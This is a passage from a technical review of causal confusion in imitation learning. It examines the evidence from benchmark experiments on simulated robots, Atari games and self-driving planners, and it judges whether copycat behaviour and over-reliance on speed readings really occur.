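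The DML-IL algorithm uses the history up to k steps ago as an instrument, where k is the time after which the cost disturbances become independent. It learns to generate plausible recent histories from the older ones and fits a policy to those. In a simulated pricing task with 20,000 recorded steps, ordinary cloning performed close to a random policy, whether or not it was given the history. ResiduIL, which handles only the disturbance, did better, and DML-IL did best. When k rose to 20 steps, DML-IL's advantage over ResiduIL almost disappeared, because history that old is a poor predictor of current demand. The ranking was similar on three simulated robots with hidden target speeds and added noise.

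The guarantee bounds the policy's gap to the expert by T²(cεν + 2δ), where ε is the remaining training error, c describes the noise, and ν grows as the instrument weakens. δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history doesn't reveal, and more recordings can't reduce it. DML-IL also learns what the expert would do given a history the expert produced. If that history leaves the hidden demand uncertain, the policy could still treat its own past prices as if the expert had set them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers generally can't verify k from data, and that the assumption of additive noise often fails in healthcare.

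### When the sensor changes

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies a hidden variable that the learner can measure only with error. It focuses on changes from outside, such as a hospital with differently calibrated devices, rather than shifts that the policy causes. These changes can also alter the right answer for a given input. In the road example, if clear and blocked roads are equally common and the camera is wrong 10% of the time, a "blocked" reading means a 90% chance that the road is blocked. If the error rate rises to 30%, that chance falls to 70%.

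They show that cloning can then be biased whether or not the policy uses the noisy measurement. A clone that uses it depends on the sensor's error rates, while one that omits it depends on how the hidden variable was related to the visible state during training, and both can change. They propose instead to target the action the expert would take most often if someone set the visible state by hand and the hidden variable kept its usual distribution. This target does not depend on the sensor's accuracy. Their algorithm, CausIL, estimates it using both the noisy measurement and the previous visible state as indirect evidence about the hidden variable.

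Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on real intensive-care records, with blood lactate as the hidden variable. They simulated the expert's decisions because the dataset contained no treatments. When they changed the measurement error, the clone that used the measurement became much less accurate, while CausIL remained stable.

CausIL gives up useful information for robustness, because its final policy ignores the measurement when it acts. A driver, for example, would ignore a camera that is right 90% of the time. Bo and Ghassami accept that using measurements usually helps when nothing changes between training and use.

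### Is a weak model in the same position?

A network that can't extract the road from a sharp image can learn the same policy as one that receives a blurred image. In both cases, the network has only a reading and the light to act on, and the right response to that pair changes after the handover. Spencer and colleagues list partial observability, optimization limits and regularization as reasons a learner can't match the expert. Swamy and colleagues call missing information a form of model misspecification.

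If the image is sharp, an engineer can reduce held-out error from 5% to zero by training a better network on the same recordings, because it can learn to brake for a blocked road. But no network can get below 5% with a blurred image, because copying the light is already the best possible prediction. If a much larger network does no better, a hidden variable becomes more likely, although inconsistent expert actions could produce the same result.

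Blurring the image also affects reweighting. A sharp image records the road's state, so the weights can depend on it even if the policy's network can't extract it. When the image is blurred, weights based only on the recorded inputs leave the 32% unchanged, and the trained policy still copies the light. The weights can instead use the expert's braking, which reveals the road's state in this example. If the expert's actions revealed the hidden state only partly, the correction would be incomplete.

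## Do the original demonstrations depend on cues the experimenters added?

The 2019 experiments that demonstrated causal misidentification do depend on an added cue. De Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks, and in each one they gave the policy the previous action as an extra input. Without that input, the clones approached the expert's performance as the number of expert demonstrations grew. Later tests show that better training can make the cue almost harmless, and that a clone can also go wrong without an added cue.

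### The 2019 test beds

MountainCar's normal inputs are the car's position and velocity, and the experimenters added the previous action as a third input, which served as the cue. Hopper's normal state has 11 numbers, and the previous action added three more. The added inputs were not labeled for the learner. In the comparison runs, random noise replaced the previous action, so both policies had the same number of inputs.

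The other three tasks were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each policy received two consecutive frames. In the version with the cue, a small white number in the lower left corner indicated the previous action. The comparison runs used the unaltered screen, which is a weaker control than random noise because it does not show whether any extra number, even one unrelated to the actions, would have hurt performance.

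All the demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning. De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the cue, and plotted reward against the number of training examples. Reward rose toward the expert's level without the cue, but with it the policy either needed many more demonstrations to reach that level or never reached it. The cases where more data overcame the cue fit the critics' view that the failure comes from limited data. Held-out error did not predict the failure, since it was often close to zero with and without the cue, and on Pong it was lower with the cue.

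### How the remedies performed

On MountainCar and Hopper, the policy-execution search, which tries out policies that ignore different inputs, closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. Dropout, the simplest alternative, blanks inputs at random during training but lets the finished policy use all of them. It helped on both tasks, but clearly less than the search.

The version that queries the expert also improved quickly on these two tasks, but it closed only part of the gap. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, de Haan and colleagues wrote that DAgger needed about 20 times as many queries to match it on MountainCar and 600 times as many on Hopper. They said the Hopper results varied so much between runs because the robot is unstable and fell over in some runs with every method. One reviewer asked whether policies that share a mistake could agree with each other and so hide the most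 informative states. De Haan and colleagues conceded that this could happen, but said that a few good queries were enough.

On the Atari games, each policy received a compressed version of the screen, which lowered its reward even without the cue. The policy-execution search did as well on Pong and UpNDown as a policy with the same compressed input but no cue, and it recovered part of the lost reward on Enduro. Dropout helped only on UpNDown. Expert queries did not work on any of the three games. De Haan and colleagues say this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

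They also checked the search's result on Pong. They took a compressed screen, replaced the inputs that the search had rejected with random values, and generated the image again. The ball and paddles stayed the same, but the added number changed or became unreadable. The search had therefore identified the cue they had added.

A result from an appendix is more awkward for the causal account. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) runs the policy during training and rewards it for behavior that a second network cannot tell apart from the expert's. On Hopper it needed about 1,500 episodes, but its training curves with and without the cue did not differ significantly. One NeurIPS reviewer of de Haan and colleagues offered a causal explanation, which is that a policy relying on the wrong input ends up in states the expert does not visit, and the second network notices. But this is also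 how critics would describe a correction for covariate shift. GAIL removed the effect of the cue without searching for causes. (It never did better than chance on the Atari games, so the result covers only one task.)

### What an added cue can prove

Adding the cue was a controlled experiment. On MountainCar and Hopper, the two policies had the same design, demonstrations and number of inputs, and differed only in whether one part of the input contained the previous action or noise. The loss of reward must therefore have come from access to the previous action. This is good evidence that the failure can occur, and stronger evidence than comparing two cameras or two datasets, which would differ in many ways at once.

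The experiment cannot show how common the failure is, because the policy received the exact previous action at every step. A policy that sees only camera images has to infer the previous action from small changes in the scene, and it may not learn to do so. To estimate how often cloning fails this way, researchers would have to count failures across a representative set of tasks, using the inputs that engineers normally use. Researchers also cannot use the added cue to decide between the two explanations, because the previous action is both a nuisance variable and the most direct route for feedback.

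De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that their test beds introduce "deliberate nuisance variables" for "ease of evaluation", and they describe the settings in which they validated their remedy as "somewhat simpler" and "synthetic". They probably made the first admission partly because of peer review. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the problem arises mostly because people "tack on the previous actions", and whether the lesson was simply not to do that. De Haan and colleagues replied that real problems often have no obvious "original" set of inputs to go back to, and that a camera image containing a dashboard light is a natural input. The published paper includes this reply almost word for word.

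The reviewer called the work important and raised the score. The other two reviewers did not object to the added cues, and one found the test tasks particularly helpful. The meta-review, which summarizes the reviewers' opinions, credits de Haan and colleagues' paper with proposing new benchmarks.

The reply answers the reviewer's practical suggestion, since an engineer often can't leave past actions out. But the five test beds do not support its claim that the problem is "pervasive" in common imitation learning settings. The evidence for that claim comes from driving experiments by other groups.

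### The 2021 rerun

Spencer and colleagues tested whether including the previous action still hurts performance when the clone is well trained. Using 25 expert demonstrations per task, they trained one set of clones on the normal state and another on the state plus the previous action. The table gives the average rewards and their spreads. Higher rewards are better.

| Task | Expert | Clone without previous action | Clone with previous action |
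|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 ± 111 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |

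On most tasks the previous action made little difference. On MountainCar, where the 2019 experiments had found a large loss, clones did slightly better with it. The clearest loss was on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, where reward fell by 17% and the spread more than doubled. If the spreads are standard deviations over seven training runs, the Walker2d loss is about one and a half standard errors, which could be chance, and the loss on Ant is less than half a standard error. Results also varied between repetitions of the same experiment. HalfCheetah clones without the previous action scored 4,605 in the main results and 4,388 in the appendix, a bigger difference than the previous action made.

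The MountainCar result also supports the critics' complaint that the 2019 cloning results were poorer than they had to be. With the cue and no remedy, the critics' plain clone took about 105 steps to reach the top. In the 2019 experiments, the causal method still needed 137 steps after 30 trial episodes. The comparison is rough because the experts and the amounts of data differed.

Spencer and colleagues explain their result by stronger optimization and different models. This is plausible for the simulated robots, whose networks had two layers of 512 units and trained for 20 million steps. The MountainCar network had a single layer of 64 units and trained for only 100,000 steps, so its size is unlikely to explain the result. The number of demonstrations may matter more. At about 100 steps each, 25 demonstrations provide around 2,500 examples for a problem with three inputs. The 2019 experiments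 had already shown that more demonstrations can offset the harm from the cue, and the rerun tested only one amount of data, which may already have been enough to keep the cue from mattering.

MountainCar is also the only one of the five original tasks that the critics repeated with the cue. They ran no Atari games, and they ran Hopper only without the previous action. The missing Hopper test matters because Walker2d, a close relative, had the largest loss in the rerun. They don't report held-out errors for these clones, so it is unclear whether the previous action made the expert easier to predict. The rerun shows that a clone can receive its previous action and still perform well, but it does not overturn the 2019 results on the other four tasks.

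### Ordinary histories instead of an added input

A more natural way to give a policy its previous action is to show it two observations in a row, because any change in a robot's joint positions reveals what the motors just did. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this on six simulated robots. They hypothesize that copycat behavior arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from what it sees. All the 2019 experiments, as they note, had added the previous action explicitly, which guaranteed the second condition.

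Wen and colleagues removed velocities and external forces from the robots' inputs, which left only joint positions. The experts had access to the full state. A policy trained on the reduced inputs can't determine how fast anything is moving from a single observation, so a second one is useful.

To stop the clone from copying, they split the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into a list of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, tries to guess the previous action from the features, and training adjusts the encoder to make this guess fail. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because the right next action is often similar to it. The adversary therefore also receives the current expert action. If e is the list of features, the encoder tries to maximize

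H(aₜ₋₁ | e, aₜ),

which is the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once the features and the current action are known. The encoder gains nothing by hiding information that the current action already reveals, so it can keep that part. They also added noise to the features and a penalty on how much information passes through them, a technique called an information bottleneck.

| Task | Reward, one observation | Reward, two observations | Reward, two observations with remedy | Held-out error, two observations | Held-out error, with remedy |
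|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 ± 148 | 1,750 ± 146 | 2,150 ± 34 | 0.0829 | 0.0860 |
| Hopper | 275 ± 40 | 293 ± 83 | 1,086 ± 262 | 0.0049 | 0.0087 |
| Humanoid | 587 ± 58 | 565 ± 80 | 671 ± 61 | 0.5470 | 0.5632 |
| Reacher | −79 ± 5 | −64 ± 4 | −54 ± 4 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 |
| Walker2d | 363 ± 86 | 592 ± 124 | 1,296 ± 288 | 0.0136 | 0.0229 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 ± 36 | 820 ± 60 | 1,250 ± 42 | 0.0309 | 0.0321 |

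The symptom that de Haan and colleagues emphasized, worse performance with more information, is almost absent here. Adding the second observation raised the reward on five of the six robots. On Humanoid the reward fell by 22 points, well within the spread between runs. The history may still have done harm through copying, but it also supplied the missing velocities, and their benefit could have outweighed that harm.

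The last three columns are better evidence. The remedy took information away from the policy, and on all six robots it raised the reward while making the expert's recorded actions harder to predict. The 2019 experiments showed the same mismatch between held-out error and performance, but here nobody had added the previous action as a cue.

Part of the gain comes from the bottleneck, which does not single out the previous action. With the bottleneck and no adversary, HalfCheetah reached 1,260 and Ant 2,030, close to the results of the full method. Spencer and colleagues cite these runs in support of their own view, describing the version without the adversary as plain cloning with a better type of model that often performs about as well as DAgger. This is fair for Ant and HalfCheetah, but on Hopper the bottleneck alone reached 473, compared with 683 for the adversary alone and 1,086 for both.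 DAgger reached 978 on Hopper with 100 expert queries and 1,120 with 1,000. The bottleneck alone beat the plain two-observation clone on every robot except Reacher, but on Hopper the gain was much larger when training also targeted the previous action.

DAgger's results also show that expert labels can repair this kind of failure. With 1,000 queries, DAgger raised the reward on Walker2d from 592 to 2,170, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The 2019 causal method did much worse, scoring 145 on Hopper and 474 on Walker2d after 100 trial episodes. Both scores were below those of the plain clones it was supposed to improve. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method needing inputs that each represent one thing, which it could not extract from these observations.

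### Were the clones really copying?

Wen and colleagues also tried to measure copying directly. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions, and compared its error on the expert's runs and the clone's. The clone's actions were more predictable on every robot. On Humanoid, the error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. They also saw copying in individual runs. A Walker2d clone fell because it kept one knee extended when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

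A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper objected that cloned policies tend to average out the noise in the expert's actions, which would make the policies more predictable even without copying. The reviewer asked for a comparison with a clone that has no history. In their reply, Wen and colleagues provided this comparison, using a clone that received the full state, including velocities, at a single moment.

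The comparison supports both sides. The clone without a history was also more predictable than the expert, which means that much of the effect does not depend on access to past observations. This clone showed nearly all of the fall in prediction error on Reacher and HalfCheetah, about 80% on Hopper, 75% on Walker2d, just over half on Ant and only 9% on Humanoid. Humanoid is therefore the clearest case of copying, and the only robot whose reward fell with a second observation.

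Predictability is an imperfect measure of copying, because a robot stuck for another reason will also act repetitively. Wen and colleagues found that less predictable clones tended to get higher rewards, but they said predictability is one factor among several. With only six robots, we can't tell from this pattern whether copying caused the failures or the failures made the actions repetitive.

The experimenters also shaped these tasks by removing the velocities. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this made the partial observability artificial, and would have preferred tasks that naturally lack information. The policies received joint positions, from which past actions are far easier to infer than from a camera image. Wen and colleagues found much weaker evidence in Atari games with ordinary histories. They told the NeurIPS reviewers that Pong, one of the main demonstrations in 2019,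 did not show the copycat problem at all, so the added number does seem to have been essential to copycat behavior in that game. On Enduro their remedy scored 27 ± 1 against 24 ± 4 for the plain clone, and on UpNDown 54 ± 3 against 50 ± 2.

### Atari games with and without the added number

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) made the largest comparison, covering 27 Atari games, in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They trained some clones on the unaltered screens and others on screens that showed the previous action as a number. The training data came from recordings of a program that was learning to play, with 20 or 50 of its last episodes for each game, and the clones received one frame at a time. The paper reports scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

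Plain cloning averaged 82.0% on the unaltered screens and 73.2% with the added number. The number lowered the score on 18 games, raised it on eight and left it unchanged on Freeway. The average loss is real but modest, and on the three games from the 2019 experiments it nearly disappears:

| Game | Unaltered screen | With the added number |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 226 | 241 |
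| UpNDown | 3,782 | 4,221 |

Two differences between the experiments could explain why the number did so little harm. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so the previous action may have given the policy useful information about the ball, whereas the two frames in the 2019 version already showed the movement. A program that is still learning may also make exploratory moves, so its previous action would predict the next one less reliably. Park and colleagues don't test either explanation, but their results mean that even an explicit cue does not reliably cause the failure, and its effect depends on the demonstrations and on what else the policy can see.

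In their results for eight games, all with the added number, plain cloning averaged 70.8% with one frame and 62.3% with four. The score fell on six of the eight, including Enduro, where it dropped from 241 to 168. This time the extra information was an ordinary history of earlier frames, and it made the clones worse, as de Haan and colleagues would predict. But the added number was present in both cases, so the comparison does not show what four frames would do on an unaltered screen.

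### A remedy that helps without the cue

Park and colleagues developed the OREO method to stop a policy from depending on any single object. They first train a network to describe each screen as a grid of codes from a set of 512. Similar objects tend to get the same code, so all the carrots in the game Gopher, for example, have similar codes. While the policy trains, the algorithm randomly selects each code with probability one half and blanks every grid cell with a selected code. The policy has to learn to act when the ball, the score or the added number is missing.

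OREO raised the average score on unaltered screens from 82.0% to 114.9%. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that OREO also corrects naturally occurring causal confusion. The result is compatible with that, but blanking parts of the input is a general way to reduce overfitting, and cruder versions also raised the score, to 91.5% with ordinary dropout and 99.0% with a method that blanks square blocks.

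OREO raised the average score by 32.9 percentage points without the added number on the screen and by 32.4 with it. If it worked by breaking the policy's reliance on misleading objects, it should have helped most when the screen contained an obvious one. Adding the number lowered a plain clone's score by 8.8 points and an OREO clone's by 9.3, so OREO did not reduce the harm from the one nuisance variable that Park and colleagues knew was there. Most of its benefit must come from handling natural nuisance variables or from better regularization, and we can't tell which from the average scores.

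Park and colleagues also tried the 2019 causal method. The public code covered only MountainCar, so they wrote their own version for Atari and had to add an extra training task before it predicted actions better than chance. Without trial episodes, it averaged 85.4% on the unaltered games and 71.7% with the added number, both close to plain cloning. On the six games where they ran it with 100 trial episodes, it improved slightly but still scored below OREO on most of them.

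### A cue that came with the game

The best evidence for a natural cue on these screens comes from a smaller experiment on Pong. The normal screen shows both players' scores, which are irrelevant to where an expert should move the paddle. Park and colleagues trained one clone on the normal screen and another with the scores masked out, then tested each on both versions. The clone trained with the scores visible played poorly on both, while the one trained without them played well on both.

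This is the same comparison as between policies A and B in the dashboard example, and here the misleading input was part of the original game. Images of what the networks responded to suggest something similar on the unaltered Enduro screen, where the plain clone focused on the scoreboard and a small area around its own car, and missed the approaching cars. Pong's scores do not repeat the previous action, so the game can lack copycat behavior and still contain a nuisance variable that harms the clone. Feedback still plays a part, because a clone that plays badly produces scores that are rare in the expert's recordings. The masking test covers only one game, but it shows that the failure does not require an added cue.

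## How often does the failure appear in driving?

De Haan and colleagues' evidence that causal misidentification is common comes from driving research by other groups. Driving is a natural place to look for it because a driver's action a tenth of a second ago nearly always predicts the next one, and most driving policies can infer what the car just did from a speed reading, a record of past positions or a series of camera images.

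Studies of the problem differ in what they can show. Some researchers change one input to a trained policy, such as the speed reading, to see whether the driving changes. If it does, the policy relies on that input, but this may be appropriate, since good drivers also take their speed into account. Others run an ablation, in which they train a second policy without the input and compare how the two drive. This shows whether the input helps or hurts, but not why. In many papers, researchers attribute a policy's bad driving to causal confusion without having changed or removed any input.

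### Three early reports about history

De Haan and colleagues wrote that giving driving policies a history had "consistently" hurt performance in earlier work. They cited three papers and said all of them showed this, but only one reports a comparison between a policy with history and one without.

The oldest account of the failure dates from 2005. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a network to steer a 50-centimeter off-road truck around obstacles, using about 95,000 pairs of images from two forward-facing cameras. The network saw only the current pair. They argued that a series of frames would show how sharply the truck was turning and that, because steering changes slowly, the network would learn to keep turning at the same rate, so the truck "would simply turn in circles". This is a clear early description of copycat behavior,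 but it is a prediction, and they report no test of a network that saw several frames.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at the self-driving car company Waymo, made a similar prediction in *ChauffeurNet*. Their policy received a drawing of the scene from above, including a trail of dots marking the car's positions over the past eight seconds. They warned that the network could "cheat" by extending the trail. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down, and would then never stop once it controlled the car. To prevent this, they erased all of the trail but the current position in half of the training examples.

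Bansal and colleagues compare five models, but all five include this precaution, so their results do not show how often a policy trained without it would have ignored stop signs. They did test whether their final model responded to the right cause, using 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles. The model behaved correctly in all of them. Because this test intervenes on the true cause, it is good evidence that the finished policy was responding to the signs.

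The third paper, *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), does contain an ablation. Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, using 2.5 million recorded frames of the game's own navigation system as the expert. Each policy received a camera image and a "plan view", a map-like picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians that software drew from the same image. In some versions, the plan view also showed the car's past positions or a road map. They tested each version in eight unfamiliar places, with ten drives in each place and about ten minutes of game time per drive. The game's navigation system intervened if the car stood still for 30 seconds.

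| Plan view | Added to the plan view | Held-out error | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at the top | Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel at the top | Road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 ± 4.49 | 4.12 ± 4.42 |
| Direction of travel at the top | Past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
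| North at the top | Nothing | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at the top | Road map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 1.92 ± 3.37 | 3.46 ± 4.02 |
| North at the top | Past positions | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

In both versions of the plan view, adding past positions improved the policy's predictions of the expert but made it drive worse. Wang and colleagues call the held-out error perplexity, but the figures are average negative log-likelihoods, so a drop from 0.989 to 0.834 means the typical probability the policy gave to the expert's actual choice rose from 37% to 43%. The distance between interventions fell by 46%, and collisions nearly doubled.

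The spreads are large, and Wang and colleagues report a single result for each design, so chance in training may account for some of the difference. Adding the road map also made the driving worse, even though a map does not reveal past actions, so part of the harm could come from adding any extra detail to the picture. But the map did not lower the held-out error, and the past positions did far more damage. Missing recovery data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues briefly disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include corrections.

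This is good evidence that an input an engineer might reasonably choose can cause the mismatch between held-out error and driving performance, but why it does so is less clear. Wang and colleagues wrote that behavioral cloning tends to overfit to the expert's data distribution, which is closer to the covariate-shift explanation. De Haan and colleagues reprinted two rows of these results and called them "strong evidence for the prevalence" of causal misidentification in realistic settings, but one experiment in one game cannot establish prevalence, however large the effect.

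### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, described a failure they call the inertia problem, in which the policy stops the car, for instance at a red light, and then has trouble driving off again. They trained policies in the CARLA simulator that received one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped in the next frame, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating.

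The numbers are similar to those for the brake light. If a car waits at a light for 30 seconds and the recording has ten frames a second, the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in 299 of the 300 frames. It is wrong only when the light turns green, but a policy that follows the rule repeats that mistake for as long as it controls the car.

Codevilla and colleagues also counted these failures, attributing a failed test drive to inertia if the car stood still, without any attempt to accelerate, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of drives that failed this way rose with the amount of training data. In most tests, policies trained on 10 hours of driving also did better overall than those trained on 50 or 100 hours. The researchers explain that the extra recordings added little variety, since all the data came from one small simulated town.

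The count is closer to a rate than anything in the three earlier papers, but it measures a symptom. A car can also stand still because the policy has not detected the green light or mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. Changing the speed reading of a stopped car would help distinguish these cases. Codevilla and colleagues instead tested a remedy. They trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action, so that it would learn the visual signs of when cars move. The policy still received the speed reading.

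| Test | Traffic | Drives completed without the extra task | Drives completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | None | 92% | 97% |
| Training town and weather | Regular | 72% | 83% |
| Training town and weather | Dense | 28% | 42% |
| New town and weather | None | 66% | 90% |
| New town and weather | Regular | 54% | 56% |
| New town and weather | Dense | 13% | 24% |

Training the network to estimate speed helped in every test, though inertia still occurred. The improvement is weak evidence about the cause, because estimating speed also makes the network learn more about the scene in general. Codevilla and colleagues credit a regularization effect. The experiments establish only a behavior that fits the theory of causal confusion. Codevilla and colleagues nevertheless present their results as confirming causal confusion in realistic driving, citing the 2018 workshop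 paper, and de Haan and colleagues cite those results as verification.

Another of their experiments makes it harder to measure how common inertia is. They trained two policies with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. One policy crashed into other cars more often. The other tended to stop even when nothing was in the way, and ran out of time more often. Across 12 training runs, success rates on tasks with traffic varied by up to 42%. A difference between two single policies can therefore come from the seed rather than from their inputs. This is also a reason for caution about the *Grand Theft Auto* results.

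The two seeds also show that inertia and collisions can trade off against each other. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that a method can avoid inertia by speeding the car up in some situations, but a wrong decision to speed up can cause a crash. The proposed policy addresses both problems by basing its actions on only two variables, which the method selects as causes from a larger set of learned features. A remedy that reduced inertia but caused more collisions could therefore look like an improvement in a study that counted only stationary cars.

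Removing the speed reading to prevent inertia can do more harm than good. In the CARLA tests by Wen and colleagues described earlier, policies without the reading completed fewer drives, and past frames hurt only the policies that had it. Those tests ablated both inputs and showed that neither is harmful in itself. When past frames are the only source of information about motion, their benefit can outweigh the harm from the copying they encourage.

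Speed is one of the causes of the expert's action, so it is not strictly a nuisance variable. A driver who wants to reach 35 kilometers an hour presses the accelerator harder at 10 than at 30. In the inertia problem, the policy gives speed too much weight and the traffic light too little. Reweighting the recordings, as Wen and colleagues did, can correct this mistake, but the 2019 causal method could not, because it only selects which inputs to keep.

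### Planners that know their own speed

Many recent driving systems are planners, which predict the car's path over the next few seconds instead of a single action. Researchers often use open-loop evaluation, in which they compare the predicted path with the one the expert took in a recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives a car, usually in a simulator, so its decisions affect the inputs it receives later.

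nuScenes, one of the most widely used open-loop benchmarks, consists of real driving recordings, and about three quarters of its scenes involve driving straight ahead. On such recordings, a car's ego status (its own speed, acceleration and recent motion) predicts much of its path. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier findings that planners can achieve competitive results from ego status and navigation commands alone, without sensor data about the road.

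AD-MLP (Zhai and colleagues, 2023) is a planner of this kind. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had a success rate of zero on Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA. But it also did badly in open-loop evaluation on the benchmark's own recordings, with an average path error of 3.64 meters. The larger versions of UniAD and VAD, two planners that use cameras, had errors of 0.73 and 0.91 meters. Bench2Drive consists of difficult situations such as merging and emergency braking, where the shortcut fails even when the planner isn't controlling the car. A good score from ego status alone therefore depends on the uneventful driving in nuScenes.

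AD-MLP is not an example of causal misidentification either. It has no view of the road, so it could not have learned to rely on its speed over a better input. Its nuScenes results show that a planner can score well on that benchmark without road images or other sensor data about the scene, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether other planners use such data.

Testing whether a camera-based planner relies on its ego status requires an intervention. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) altered the speed reading of trained planners and left the camera images unchanged. They compared VAD with their own planner, AdaptiveAD, which has one branch that interprets the scene without ego status, another that uses it, and a network that combines the two branches' proposals. The driving scores in the table come from Bench2Drive's closed-loop routes, and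 higher is better.

| Speed reading | VAD, path error on nuScenes | AdaptiveAD, path error on nuScenes | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.14 | 9.42 |

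Both planners rely on the speed reading. Setting it to zero also cut VAD's success rate on the closed-loop routes from 16.9% to 3.5%. Tang and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance and a form of causal confusion, but a faultless planner would do badly on the same test. A car traveling at 10 meters per second covers 30 meters in three seconds. If its planner receives a speed of zero, it might reasonably plan to pull away at 2 meters per second squared, which would cover only 9 meters in that time. The planned path would end 21 meters short of the true one, even though the planner had made no causal error.

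The half-speed result is more informative. When the speed reading was halved, VAD's driving score fell by only 7%, from 44.35 to 41.22, though its success rate fell more, from 16.9% to 13.2%. A planner that simply maintained whatever speed it read would have slowed to half its real speed, then to half of that, and soon stopped. So VAD cannot have been merely copying its speed reading. It was presumably also using the images, either to estimate the car's speed or to set a target speed.

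AdaptiveAD had smaller errors than VAD under every change, but it also started with a smaller error. When the speed reading was set to zero, AdaptiveAD's error grew to 8.7 times its original size and VAD's to 9.1 times, so the two were about equally sensitive in relative terms. The difference was much larger when the reading was set to 100 meters per second, a speed no car in the recordings would reach. AdaptiveAD's error then grew to 11 times its original size and VAD's to more than 20 times.

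The component tests of AdaptiveAD come closer to an ablation. Tang and colleagues replaced a single branch that used ego status with the two-branch design before adding their other improvements. The average path error on nuScenes rose from 0.57 to 0.62 meters, while the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. Causal misidentification predicts this pattern of a worse fit to the expert but safer plans. However, the complete planner still had access to ego status through its second branch, and it never controlled a car in this test.

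A year later, two of the same researchers and their colleagues repeated the speed test in *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They set the speed reading to zero for a smaller version of VAD and for CausalVAD, a new planner trained with a causal correction. On nuScenes, the small VAD's error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 meters, and CausalVAD's rose from 0.54 to 4.80 meters. Both errors again grew by similar factors, 9.4 and 8.9. CausalVAD also scored higher than the small VAD on the closed-loop routes of Bench2Drive, 49.83 against 42.73, but the paper reports those scores only with a correct speed reading.

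*CausalVAD* also addresses a different problem from the one that motivates it. Tang and colleagues open with the danger that a planner mistakes its own past motion for the cause of its next maneuver. Their method instead corrects for correlations between objects that often appear together, such as pedestrians and strollers, and between certain traffic situations and places on the map. None of the three sources of confounding they identify is the car's own motion. The smaller error with a false speed reading may be a side effect of better perception, since a planner that perceives the scene well relies less on its speed reading.

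They also compared straight driving with turning, reasoning that a planner that had learned "drive straight" as a default would do worse in turns. The small VAD's path error was 0.75 meters on straight stretches and 1.07 meters in turns, but its collision rate was lower in turns, at 0.29% compared with 0.48%. Turns are harder to predict for any planner, so the larger error does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

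### The gap between recorded and live driving

Several recent papers go further and attribute planners' general tendency to do well in open-loop evaluation but badly in closed-loop evaluation to causal confusion. Huang and colleagues call it the most significant factor in closed-loop performance. In their view, it arises because human drivers do not follow an ideal path. A driver may wander slightly from the center of the lane for reasons not visible in the scene, and the planner links these deviations to irrelevant features.

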